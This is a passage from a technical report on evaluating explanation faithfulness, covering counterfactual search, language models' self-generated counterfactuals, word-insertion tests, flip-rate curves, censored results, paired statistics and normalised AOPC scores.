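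Research on counterfactuals deals with the same trade-off one input at a time. A counterfactual is an altered input for which the model gives a different, specified output, such as approving a loan it had refused. It is valid if it really changes the prediction and minimal if it changes the input no more than needed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for the altered input x′ that minimises:

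λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y′ is the target output, and d is the distance between x and x′. The weight λ sets how much reaching the target matters relative to staying close to the original input.

Suppose moving a feature by t raises the model's score by t. The target is a rise of 1, and the prediction flips once the score has risen by 0.8. The search minimises λ(1 − t)² + t, which is smallest at t = 1 − 1/(2λ), or at t = 0 if λ is 0.5 or less.

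| Weight λ | Size of the edit | Flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0.50 | no |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | yes |
| 5 | 0.90 | yes |
| 50 | 0.99 | yes |

With a low weight the search leaves the input unchanged, and with a high weight it goes almost all the way to the target. Wachter and colleagues raise the weight, λ, in steps until the output is close enough to y′. In the example this produces an edit of nearly 1, although 0.8 would have been enough, because the target lies well beyond the point where the prediction flips. Setting the target just past that point avoids the excess.

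The distance measure determines which features the search changes. In one example, a small neural network predicts law students' first-year grades from race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the search looks for changes that would raise the predicted grade to the average. With squared differences and no correction for units, it raises the student's grade average to an impossible 8.4. With L1 distance weighted by median absolute deviation, it leaves the grade average unchanged and raises the exam score to 34.9.

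*Generative Counterfactuals for Neural Networks via Attribute-Informed Perturbation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applies the weight to the distance instead, so raising the weight makes the edits smaller. It also requires the altered input to resemble real data, which is meant to exclude the adversarial patterns that a search for the smallest change can find.

A tester could score perturbation tests in a similar way, as the flip rate minus a weight times the share of words edited. For the attributed edits in the flip table, the best edit size is 60% with a weight of 0.5, 40% with a weight of 1, and 20% with a weight of 2. The results don't show which weight is right. Subtracting the flip rate of random edits avoids this arbitrary choice, because that rate measures how often edits of the same size flip the prediction without the explanation.

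### Counterfactuals that models write about their own decisions

Mayne and colleagues measured the trade-off exactly. They knew the smallest edit that would flip each prediction, which people testing attribution methods almost never know. However, they tested counterfactuals that language models write about their own decisions, not attributions, so their results don't show whether any attribution method is faithful.

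The researchers could identify the true minimal counterfactual for each row because their tables contained every combination of the allowed values. One table had 1,920 people described by age and education, another had 1,600 houses, and the third had 1,936 heart patients. Seven models (Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3) predicted an outcome for every row, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000. The true minimal counterfactual for a row was the closest row with the opposite prediction.

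For each row, the researchers also asked the model to change the values so that it would have made the opposite prediction. They checked the answer by giving the edited row to the model in a new conversation. They scored each valid counterfactual by its excess distance:

excess distance = distance to the model's counterfactual − distance to the closest valid one

If the closest valid row is 0.05 away by Gower's distance and the model's answer is 0.47 away, the excess distance is the difference, 0.42. A perfect answer has an excess distance of 0, and a distance of 1 is the full span of the data.

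When o3 was not told to keep its edits small, all its counterfactuals were valid, but they overshot by an average of 0.16 of the data's span on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When the target was a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the table 46% of the time. Choosing that house flips the prediction but doesn't show which feature mattered or where the model's decision boundary lies. Across all models and tables, only 2.89% of the answers were minimal counterfactuals.

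On the income data, asking for the smallest possible edit lowered average validity from 97.14% to 36.30%. The validity of o3's counterfactuals fell to around 40%, although the valid ones now overshot by only 0.01 to 0.02.

Those low figures are partly due to selection. A model that makes tiny edits flips the prediction only for rows already close to the boundary, and excess distance leaves out the failures. The share of exact matches, which counts every row, rose to only 14.9% on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any table.

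Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern under four distance measures, using Llama 3.3 70B on house prices. They rescaled each measure so that the largest distance between two rows was 1.

| Distance measure | Validity, no limit | Excess distance, no limit | Validity, smallest edit | Excess distance, smallest edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gower's distance | 100% | 0.139 | 15.2% | 0.031 |
| MAD-weighted L1 | 100% | 0.140 | 12.7% | 0.017 |
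| Weighted L2 | 100% | 0.103 | 11.9% | 0.0001 |
| Embedding distance | 100% | 0.585 | 11.9% | 0.128 |

It also held when they reworded the request in 20 ways and when they made the model's answers more random.

Mayne and colleagues then looked for the cause of the failures. Unstable predictions can't explain them, because 91.4% of Llama's invalid counterfactuals on the income data stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. Poor arithmetic can't explain all of them either. The three models trained to reason at length picked the closest of four houses at least 98% of the time, but they also failed to produce counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal.

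A more likely cause is that the models don't try to predict their own behaviour. In 30 reasoning traces from the larger DeepSeek model, the researchers found no explicit attempt to do so, and the traces often referred to the decision boundary of some other model. Telling the DeepSeek model to predict its own answers step by step raised validity only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

### Do larger and newer models narrow the gap?

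Larger models do better, at least on text, but it is less clear whether newer ones do. Kalyvas and colleagues ran their September 2026 study on ten Llama 3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, edited it to reverse its own prediction, and classified the result. The researchers recorded the flip rate, the edit distance, the embedding similarity, and the share of edits that fell inside passages people had marked as evidence. The table compares the smallest and largest models in each family when given plain instructions.

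| Models and task | Flip rate | Normalised edit distance | Edits inside marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B → 70B, film reviews | 3.0% → 82.4% | 0.50 → 0.12 | 33% → 44% |
| Qwen 1.5B → 72B, film reviews | 16.6% → 94.0% | 0.39 → 0.22 | 29% → 54% |
| Llama 1B → 70B, e-SNLI | 22.4% → 87.2% | 0.26 → 0.22 | 24% → 49% |
| Qwen 1.5B → 72B, e-SNLI | 52.8% → 93.7% | 0.24 → 0.23 | 32% → 49% |

The largest models flipped far more predictions with smaller edits. Across all settings, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Model size correlated strongly with the flip rate (0.87) and with the share of edits inside marked evidence (0.78), but only weakly with how close the edited text stayed to the original (0.32 by edit distance and 0.16 by embedding similarity).

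Changing the prompt produced the same trade-off. One prompt asked the model to list the words behind its prediction and then change only those. With this prompt, the three largest Qwen models made smaller edits on both tasks, and more of the edits fell inside the marked evidence, but there were fewer flips. On film reviews, the 32B model's edit distance fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and its flip rate from 92.0% to 82.4%.

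Kalyvas and colleagues argue that this prompt makes the explanations look better to people while making them less faithful. Their figures don't support this as a general rule, since the flip rate was higher than with plain instructions in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task and lower in nine.

A high flip rate is also weak evidence that a model can accurately describe how it makes decisions. Anyone could probably flip a classifier's prediction on a negative review by rewriting it as a positive one, without knowing anything about the classifier. Nobody knows the smallest edit that would flip a prediction on free text, so an edit distance of 0.12 may be far more than necessary. That is about 60 words in a 500-word review, whereas MiCE flipped one prediction by changing a rating from 7/10 to 4/10.

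The study can't show whether newer models do better, because its models date from 2024. Mayne and colleagues included several newer models and found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance on their task.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested three language models on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. Across ten datasets, the models' explanations of their own decisions were often unstable and only weakly faithful. Methods that tried many edits and observed the resulting predictions were much more trustworthy but required far more model runs. Starting the search from the model's own explanation gave results of similar quality with as little as a tenth of the computation.

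Training aimed at the trade-off has helped somewhat. *MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3 and Gemma3 models write several counterfactuals for each text and scored each one with a weighted sum that rewards reaching the target label, moving the model's class scores in the right direction and making few edits. It then trained the models to prefer the best-scoring version to the worst. Validity rose by an average of 12.55% relative to prompting alone, and the edited texts stayed slightly closer in meaning to the originals. But for Gemma3-4B on a topic classification task, validity rose only from 62% to 68%.

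Other training aims to teach models the self-prediction they lack. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that models trained to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own behaviour became substantially better at it, including on a kind of test unlike the training. However, predicting the effect of a given edit is easier than finding the smallest edit that changes the answer.

### Inserting a random adjective

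In some tests, an edit that leaves the prediction unchanged provides no information about the explanation. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) test explanations that models write in words. They insert a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, then have the model predict and explain again. If the prediction changes, the explanation should mention the new word, since inserting it caused the change.

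*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with Qwen2.5-72B. The model was given a text about a man sweeping the ground near someone entering a building, and its output was that this didn't settle whether the man was outdoors. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", its output was that he was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not "greyish", so the explanation failed the test.

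If the prediction had stayed the same, the omission of "greyish" would not have shown whether the explanation was faithful, because faithful and unfaithful explanations can both leave out a word that made no difference.

How testers count these cases affects the score. Atanasova and colleagues tried up to 16 random insertions per input and compared them with insertions written by a trained editor model. The table gives the results for one of their models on e-SNLI.

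| Source of the inserted words | Inputs with a flip | Explanations that omit the word, as a share of flips | The same, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 37.2% | 54.9% | 20.4% |
| Editor model | 55.0% | 41.3% | 22.8% |

Among the explanations that the test could judge, a smaller share failed with the editor. The last column is slightly higher with the editor, which makes the explanations look worse, but only because the editor found more flips. That column also counts every input without a flip as if the explanation had passed, so a model whose predictions rarely change will look faithful whatever its explanations contain.

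Flips can be very rare in large models. Siegel and colleagues kept only the 5% of insertions that read most naturally. On ComVE, where the model must identify which of two sentences violates common sense, 1.4% of these insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's prediction, which leaves about 280 informative cases out of 20,000.

The other cases become useful if the tester measures how far the probabilities move. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) scores explanations by the correlation between the size of this shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Faithful explanations should mention influential words more often than words with little effect. The score also exposes explanations that just repeat the input, which would pass the original test perfectly. On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 70B's explanations omitted the inserted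 word in only 24.1% of flips, the model's best result on three datasets. But the correlation was just 0.083, because the explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question whether or not those parts mattered.

An unchanged prediction is often ambiguous in tests of attributions. If editing the top-ranked 5% of words doesn't change the prediction, the ranking may be wrong, or editing any other 5% might not flip it either. Comparing the drop in confidence with the drop after random edits can help distinguish these possibilities.

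### When the smallest edit is the wrong aim

Small edits can miss important words when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a classifier labels "The acting is superb and the script is brilliant" as positive if it finds either "superb" or "brilliant". Deleting only one of them doesn't change the prediction, so with a budget of one word, a perfect explanation does no better than a random one. Leave-one-out scores both words at zero for the same reason. With a budget of two words, deleting the two that a perfect explanation ranks highest always flips the prediction, while deleting a random pair has a 1 in 36 chance of flipping it.

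A review with five compliments may keep its positive label until all five are deleted. The smallest deletion that flips the prediction is then fairly large, and an explanation that ranks all five compliments at the top should score well. For such texts, the tester can delete words in the order the explanation ranks them until the prediction flips, then compare the number deleted with the number needed in a random order.

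An editor can flip the prediction without testing the redundancy, for example by adding "but I hated it" and leaving both compliments in place. Removing all the evidence for the original prediction is a better test of which words produced it than finding the smallest edit that outweighs that evidence.

Another problem arises when a decision depends on several features together. If a bank's model approves a loan only when income and savings are both high, lowering either one turns an approval into a rejection. The smallest edit lowers whichever is closer to its threshold and leaves the other unchanged, although both were necessary. Wachter and colleagues warn that a feature the counterfactual leaves unchanged may still have mattered. In their law school example, the same network scored black and white students and used race as an input, but the counterfactuals changed race only for black students.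 They suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, which a search can find by starting from different random points.

Scores for single words can't show that a combination of words matters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking model for which the name "Rodney" matters because it appears in both the claim and the evidence. The thesis therefore also studies explanations that score pairs and groups of words.

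Minimal counterfactuals lie next to the decision boundary, where predictions are least stable. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question, Llama's predictions were consistent except in a narrow band around the boundary. A flip inside that band may disappear with the next rewording. A tester could get more stable flips, with slightly larger edits, by requiring the new class to reach a probability of at least 0.6 instead of just over 0.5.

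## Turning flip results into a comparison of methods

For each input and attribution method, a flip test records the edit size at which the prediction first flipped, or records that it never flipped. Which method looks best can depend on how the tester treats the inputs whose predictions never flipped.

### Averages with a cap

In their test with an editor model, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh stop at 50% masking and count every text whose prediction hasn't flipped by then as 50%. The average therefore mixes how often edits flip predictions with how early they do so. An average of 40% could mean that every prediction flipped at 40%, or that a quarter flipped at 10% and the rest hadn't flipped by 50%, since 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 50 = 40.

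A simple model makes these averages easier to read. Suppose each text that hasn't flipped yet has the same chance q of flipping at each of the five steps. Every text goes through the first step, a share 1 − q goes through the second, (1 − q)² through the third, and so on. Each step adds 10 points, so:

capped average = 10 × (1 − (1 − q)⁵) ÷ q

share flipped by the end = 1 − (1 − q)⁵

With the fine-tuned Gemma model, SST-2 sentences and the Pythia-1.4B editor, a random order averaged 44.6%, which implies that q is about 0.057 and that about a quarter of the texts flipped. Gradient norm averaged 33.5%, which implies that q is about 0.2 and that about two thirds flipped. The 11-point gap between the averages therefore corresponds to a gap of more than 40 points between the flip rates.

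The table compares the model's flip rates with the published ones. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the average share of text masked, counting only the texts that flipped.

| Attribution method | Capped average | Flip rate implied by the model | Published flip rate | Average among flipped texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 68% | 67.5% | 25.6% |
| Erasure | 35.5% | 61% | 56.5% | 24.3% |
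| Gradient × input | 40.5% | 43% | 32.0% | 20.3% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 28% | 22.0% | 23.2% |
| Random order | 44.6% | 25% | 22.5% | 26.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7% | 21% | 18.5% | 26.8% |

The model is almost exactly right for gradient norm and close for the random order, but it predicts far too many flips for gradient × input. That method flipped texts early, but fewer of them than its average suggests. The chance of flipping a given text may fall as masking increases, or the texts may differ, with easy ones flipping at the first steps and only hard ones remaining.

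### Leaving out the inputs that never flip

Averaging only over the flipped texts avoids the cap but gives a worse comparison. In the last column of the table, KernelSHAP ranks ahead of erasure and gradient norm, although it flipped slightly fewer texts than a random order. Gradient norm flipped three times as many texts as a random order, but its advantage almost disappears in that column.

Each method's average covers only the texts it flipped, so the averages cover different texts. Suppose method A flips 40 easy texts at 10% masking and 40 hard ones at 40%, while method B flips only the easy texts, also at 10%. A did at least as well as B on every text. Its average is much worse, at 25% against B's 10%, only because it includes the hard texts.

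### Flip-rate curves

A flip-rate curve shows the share of inputs whose predictions have flipped by each edit size. Its height shows how often predictions flip and its shape shows how early, while a capped average mixes the two into one number.

The capped average is the area above this curve up to the cap, so moving the cap can change which method ranks first. Suppose method A flips 30% of inputs at an edit size of 10% and no more after that, while method B flips none until an edit size of 30%, when it flips 70%. With a cap of 50%, A's average is 38% and B's is 36%, so B ranks first because its average is lower. With a cap of 30%, A's average is 24% and B's is 30%, so A ranks first. The curves show that A flips more inputs with small edits and B flips more with large ones.

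A prediction can also flip at 20% and flip back at 30%, so the number of predictions that differ from the original can fall as the edit size grows, while the number that have flipped at least once cannot. The tester should say which number the graph shows. If an editor makes a new attempt at each size, the number that have flipped at least once also rises partly because of the extra attempts.

### Censored results

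A text that hasn't flipped by 50% is a censored observation. Its flip point, if it has one, lies above 50%. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study, and testers can use their methods.

If every input has the same cap, the flip-rate curve needs no correction. But a tester may have to stop early on some inputs, for example because the computing budget runs out. The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses each input for as long as it stays in the test:

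share unflipped after step k = the product, over all steps up to k, of (1 − flips at that step ÷ inputs tested at that step)

Suppose 20 of 100 inputs flip at an edit size of 10%. The tester then has to stop testing 40 of the remaining 80, and 10 of the other 40 flip at 20%. The estimated share still unflipped is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so an estimated 40% have flipped. Counting the 40 stopped inputs as unflipped would give 30%, and dropping them would give 50%.

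The estimate assumes that the stopped inputs would have flipped at the same rate as the others. If the budget ran out on long texts, and long texts are harder to flip, 40% is too high.

The median flip point, the edit size by which half the inputs have flipped, is a useful single number because raising the cap doesn't change it. For gradient norm on SST-2 it is at most 50%, since 67.5% of the texts flipped. For the random order, we know only that it is above 50%.

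Some inputs have no flip point. Chan and colleagues point out that a flip is less likely when the model gives the original text the same class as an empty one. If a classifier labels an empty text "negative", a negative review may stay negative however many words the tester deletes. Their measure of the fraction of words needed for a flip gives such a review a score of 1, the same as a review that flips only when the tester deletes its last word. Reporting flip rates separately for each original class would expose this problem.

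### Comparing methods on the same inputs

Some inputs are easy to flip with any method and others are hard, so a comparison is more precise when every method edits the same inputs. In an invented test on 200 inputs at one edit size, A flips 90 and B flips 70:

| | B flips | B doesn't flip |
|---|---|---|
| A flips | 60 | 30 |
| A doesn't flip | 10 | 100 |

A leads by 10 percentage points. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 19.6 points. A paired analysis uses the 40 inputs on which the methods differ. If A alone flips b inputs, B alone flips c, and there are n inputs in total:

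standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

This gives 3.1 points and an interval of about 4 to 16. The same 200 inputs now provide much clearer evidence that A is better.

Pairing also helps with censored flip points. If A flips a text at 20% and B hasn't flipped it by 50%, A did better, whatever B's flip point is. The tester can count the texts on which each method flipped first and use a sign test to check whether the split is more uneven than coin tosses would usually produce. Texts that neither method flipped are ties, and the tester should report how many there were.

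For curves and averages, a bootstrap gives intervals without a special formula. The tester randomly draws a sample of the original size from the inputs, with replacement, and recalculates the difference between the methods. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. When drawing an input, the tester must keep all the methods' results for it together. If several inputs come from the same document, the tester should draw whole documents.

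Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh give no intervals for their flip rates, but their sample sizes allow a rough calculation that ignores pairing. On SST-2, gradient norm leads the random order by 45 points, with an interval of about 36 to 54. On AG-News with the same editor, the best method was erasure, but its 6-point lead could be due to chance because the interval is about −2 to 14. Results for each text would allow a paired calculation, which would probably narrow both intervals.

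Comparing many methods also produces false positives. Six methods make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good, testing each pair at a 5% significance threshold would produce an average of 0.75 false differences per dataset. The tester can correct for this or name the few comparisons that matter before running the test.

### Flips or changes in confidence

To compare flip measures with measures of confidence, Chan and colleagues estimated what they call diagnosticity, the probability that a faithfulness measure gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

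diagnosticity = P(the measure rates u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Nobody knows which of two real attributions is more faithful, so they paired real attributions with random scores and assumed the real ones were more faithful. They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models, BERT and a convolutional network. The table gives the averages over the datasets.

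| Measure | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip after removing the top word | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |
| Fraction of words removed before a flip | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Correlation of scores with the effect of removing each word | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Correlation of scores with confidence as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
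| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |

Comprehensiveness did best on both models. It also took about one-eighth as many model runs as searching for the fraction of words needed for a flip.

The figures for removing the top word are very low because neither edit flipped the prediction on most texts, and Chan and colleagues count a tie as a failure. They don't mean that random scores usually won. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, count a tie as half a success, so an uninformative measure gets 50%. Even if random scores never won, this rule would raise BERT's 8.1% only to 54%. One-word flips are therefore a poor way to compare explanations under either rule.

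Chan and colleagues prove that if the real attribution in every pair is better with probability above 1 − ε, their estimate is off by less than ε. This guarantee is useful only when ε is small, and it may sometimes be large, since KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random order on SST-2 in the editor test. Telling a real attribution from random scores is also easier than ranking two good methods. The results may not carry over to other tasks, since all three datasets were for text classification.

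Zaman and Srivastava avoid random scores by changing what a model treats as true. In one example, they ask whether Rihanna is a singer. They give one copy of the model the false fact that she is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies answer "no", but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, so Zaman and Srivastava know which explanation a good measure should rate higher.

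The tested measures evaluate explanations written in words, not attributions. Four of them corrupt an explanation that the model reads before answering. The yes-or-no version records whether the answer changes, and the continuous version records how far the probability of the original answer falls. The table gives the diagnosticity of both versions for Qwen2.5-7B on two of four tasks.

| What happens to the explanation | Fact-checking, yes or no | Fact-checking, continuous | Multi-step reasoning, yes or no | Multi-step reasoning, continuous |
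|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | 0.496 | 0.756 | 0.488 | 0.468 |
| Replaced with dots | 0.500 | 0.828 | 0.495 | 0.682 |
| Given a mistake | 0.493 | 0.534 | 0.485 | 0.542 |
| Reworded (the answer should stay the same) | 0.571 | 0.556 | 0.510 | 0.448 |

Across all four tasks, the continuous version had higher diagnosticity in 12 of 16 comparisons. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that continuous measures are generally more diagnostic but can be sensitive to noise and the choice of model.

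For example, the dots test normally replaces every character of the explanation with three dots. Replacing the whole explanation with a single set of three dots improved diagnosticity on three tasks and left it about the same on the fourth. On an analogy task, the original version's diagnosticity was 0.934 for an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, 0.358 for one with 32 billion and 0.218 for one with 72 billion. A value below 0.5 means that the measure usually rated the unfaithful explanation higher. However, the models often didn't adopt the false facts on this task, so the faithful and unfaithful labels may be swapped in some pairs.

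The advantage of continuous measures also depends on the explanations. The researchers wrote most of their explanations to mention the false fact. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote its own, the continuous dots test's score fell to between 0.485 and 0.528 on the four tasks, about the level of guessing.

The drop in confidence is still the better main measure for comparing attribution methods, because every input contributes to it. Testers should also report flip rates, which are easier to interpret, because a tiny shift in confidence may not matter in practice. If the two measures rank the methods differently, the tester should check whether a few inputs with very large drops determine the average and whether the result holds with a different replacement operator.

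### Scores from different models

Neither kind of score can be compared across models. Exact attributions get a comprehensiveness score of 0.75 on the first of Edin and colleagues' two weighted sums, and a higher score of 0.90 on the second because it relies on fewer features.

Comprehensiveness also depends on how a model combines features. In another of their examples, the model adds 0.7 to its output if either of two features is present and 0.3 if either of two others is. Its comprehensiveness ranges from 0.325 to 0.6, depending on the order of removal. If the model instead requires both features in each pair, the range is 0.65 to 0.925. The worst explanation of the second model therefore scores higher than the best explanation of the first.

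Their solution is to rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any order of removal can produce for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

The ranges are 0.50 to 0.75 for the first weighted sum and 0.35 to 0.90 for the second. After rescaling, both exact attributions score 1, and a raw score of 0.70 becomes 0.80 for the first sum and 0.64 for the second.

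The ranges also differ widely between real networks. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

Trying every order is feasible only for very short texts, since 12 words can be ordered in 479 million ways. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds orders one word at a time and keeps only the few most promising at each step. Keeping five was enough on most datasets, but AG-News needed 1,000, perhaps because several words have to be removed together before the prediction changes. With five, a 100-word text took about a minute on one powerful graphics processor, and a 512-token text took about ten minutes.

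Normalising changed the rankings of models much more than the rankings of attribution methods. The rank correlation between raw and normalised scores was 0.81 to 0.99 for attribution methods within a model, but fell as low as 0.25 for comparisons between models. Rescaling can't change the order of methods on a single input, but it can change their order once scores are averaged, because inputs with a narrow range then count for more. A tester who compares methods on one model can usually skip the extra computation.

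Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compare raw scores across models. In one of them, Hase and colleagues trained a model on fragments of text, and comprehensiveness fell. The highest possible score may have fallen too, in which case the drop wouldn't show that the explanations became less faithful.

Normalising doesn't make the edited inputs any more natural, and a score of 1 shows only that no tested order did better. Edin and colleagues suspect that flip measures have the same problem across models, and their two weighted sums can illustrate it. Suppose each model predicts "positive" when its output is above 0.5. Removing the most important feature takes the second model from 1.0 to 0.3, which flips its prediction. The first model falls only to 0.6 and needs a second removal to flip. The edit size is therefore 50% for the first model and 25% for the second,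 although both explanations are exactly right.

### A comparison that reverses

In an invented comparison on 200 reviews, method A highlights single words that make up 20% of each review, and method B highlights whole phrases that make up 40%. Deleting the highlighted words flips 60% of predictions for A and 72% for B, so B seems better by 12 percentage points.

Both methods also rank the words, so the tester can delete the same number of words for each method. In a separate run, the tester deletes that many words at random.

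| Words deleted | Flips with A | Flips with B | Flips with random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| 20% | 60% | 38% | 18% |
| 30% | 72% | 55% | 38% |
| 40% | 80% | 72% | 62% |

Method A does better than method B at every edit size. The original comparison used A's result at 20% and B's at 40%, where random deletions flip 62% of predictions. A beat random deletions by 42 percentage points at 20%, and B beat them by 10 points at 40%.

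The tester had chosen 20% as the main edit size using separate data. At that size, both methods flip 62 reviews, A alone flips 58, B alone flips 14, and neither flips the other 66. A's flip rate is 22 percentage points higher than B's, with a paired 95% interval of about 14 to 30. If B had produced only an unranked set of words, the tester could still have compared each method with random deletions of the same size, although comparing the two methods directly at matched sizes is more convincing.

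### What to report

A published comparison should state:

- the model, the dataset, the number of inputs and the reason for leaving any out
- the measure of edit size, the replacement operator and, if there is an editor, how many attempts it makes
- how the tester chose the main edit size, and on which data
- the flip rate and the average drop in confidence at every tested size, for each method and for matched random edits
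- how many inputs never flipped, and how any average counts them
- the difference between methods on the same inputs, with an interval, the number of ties and the number of comparisons made
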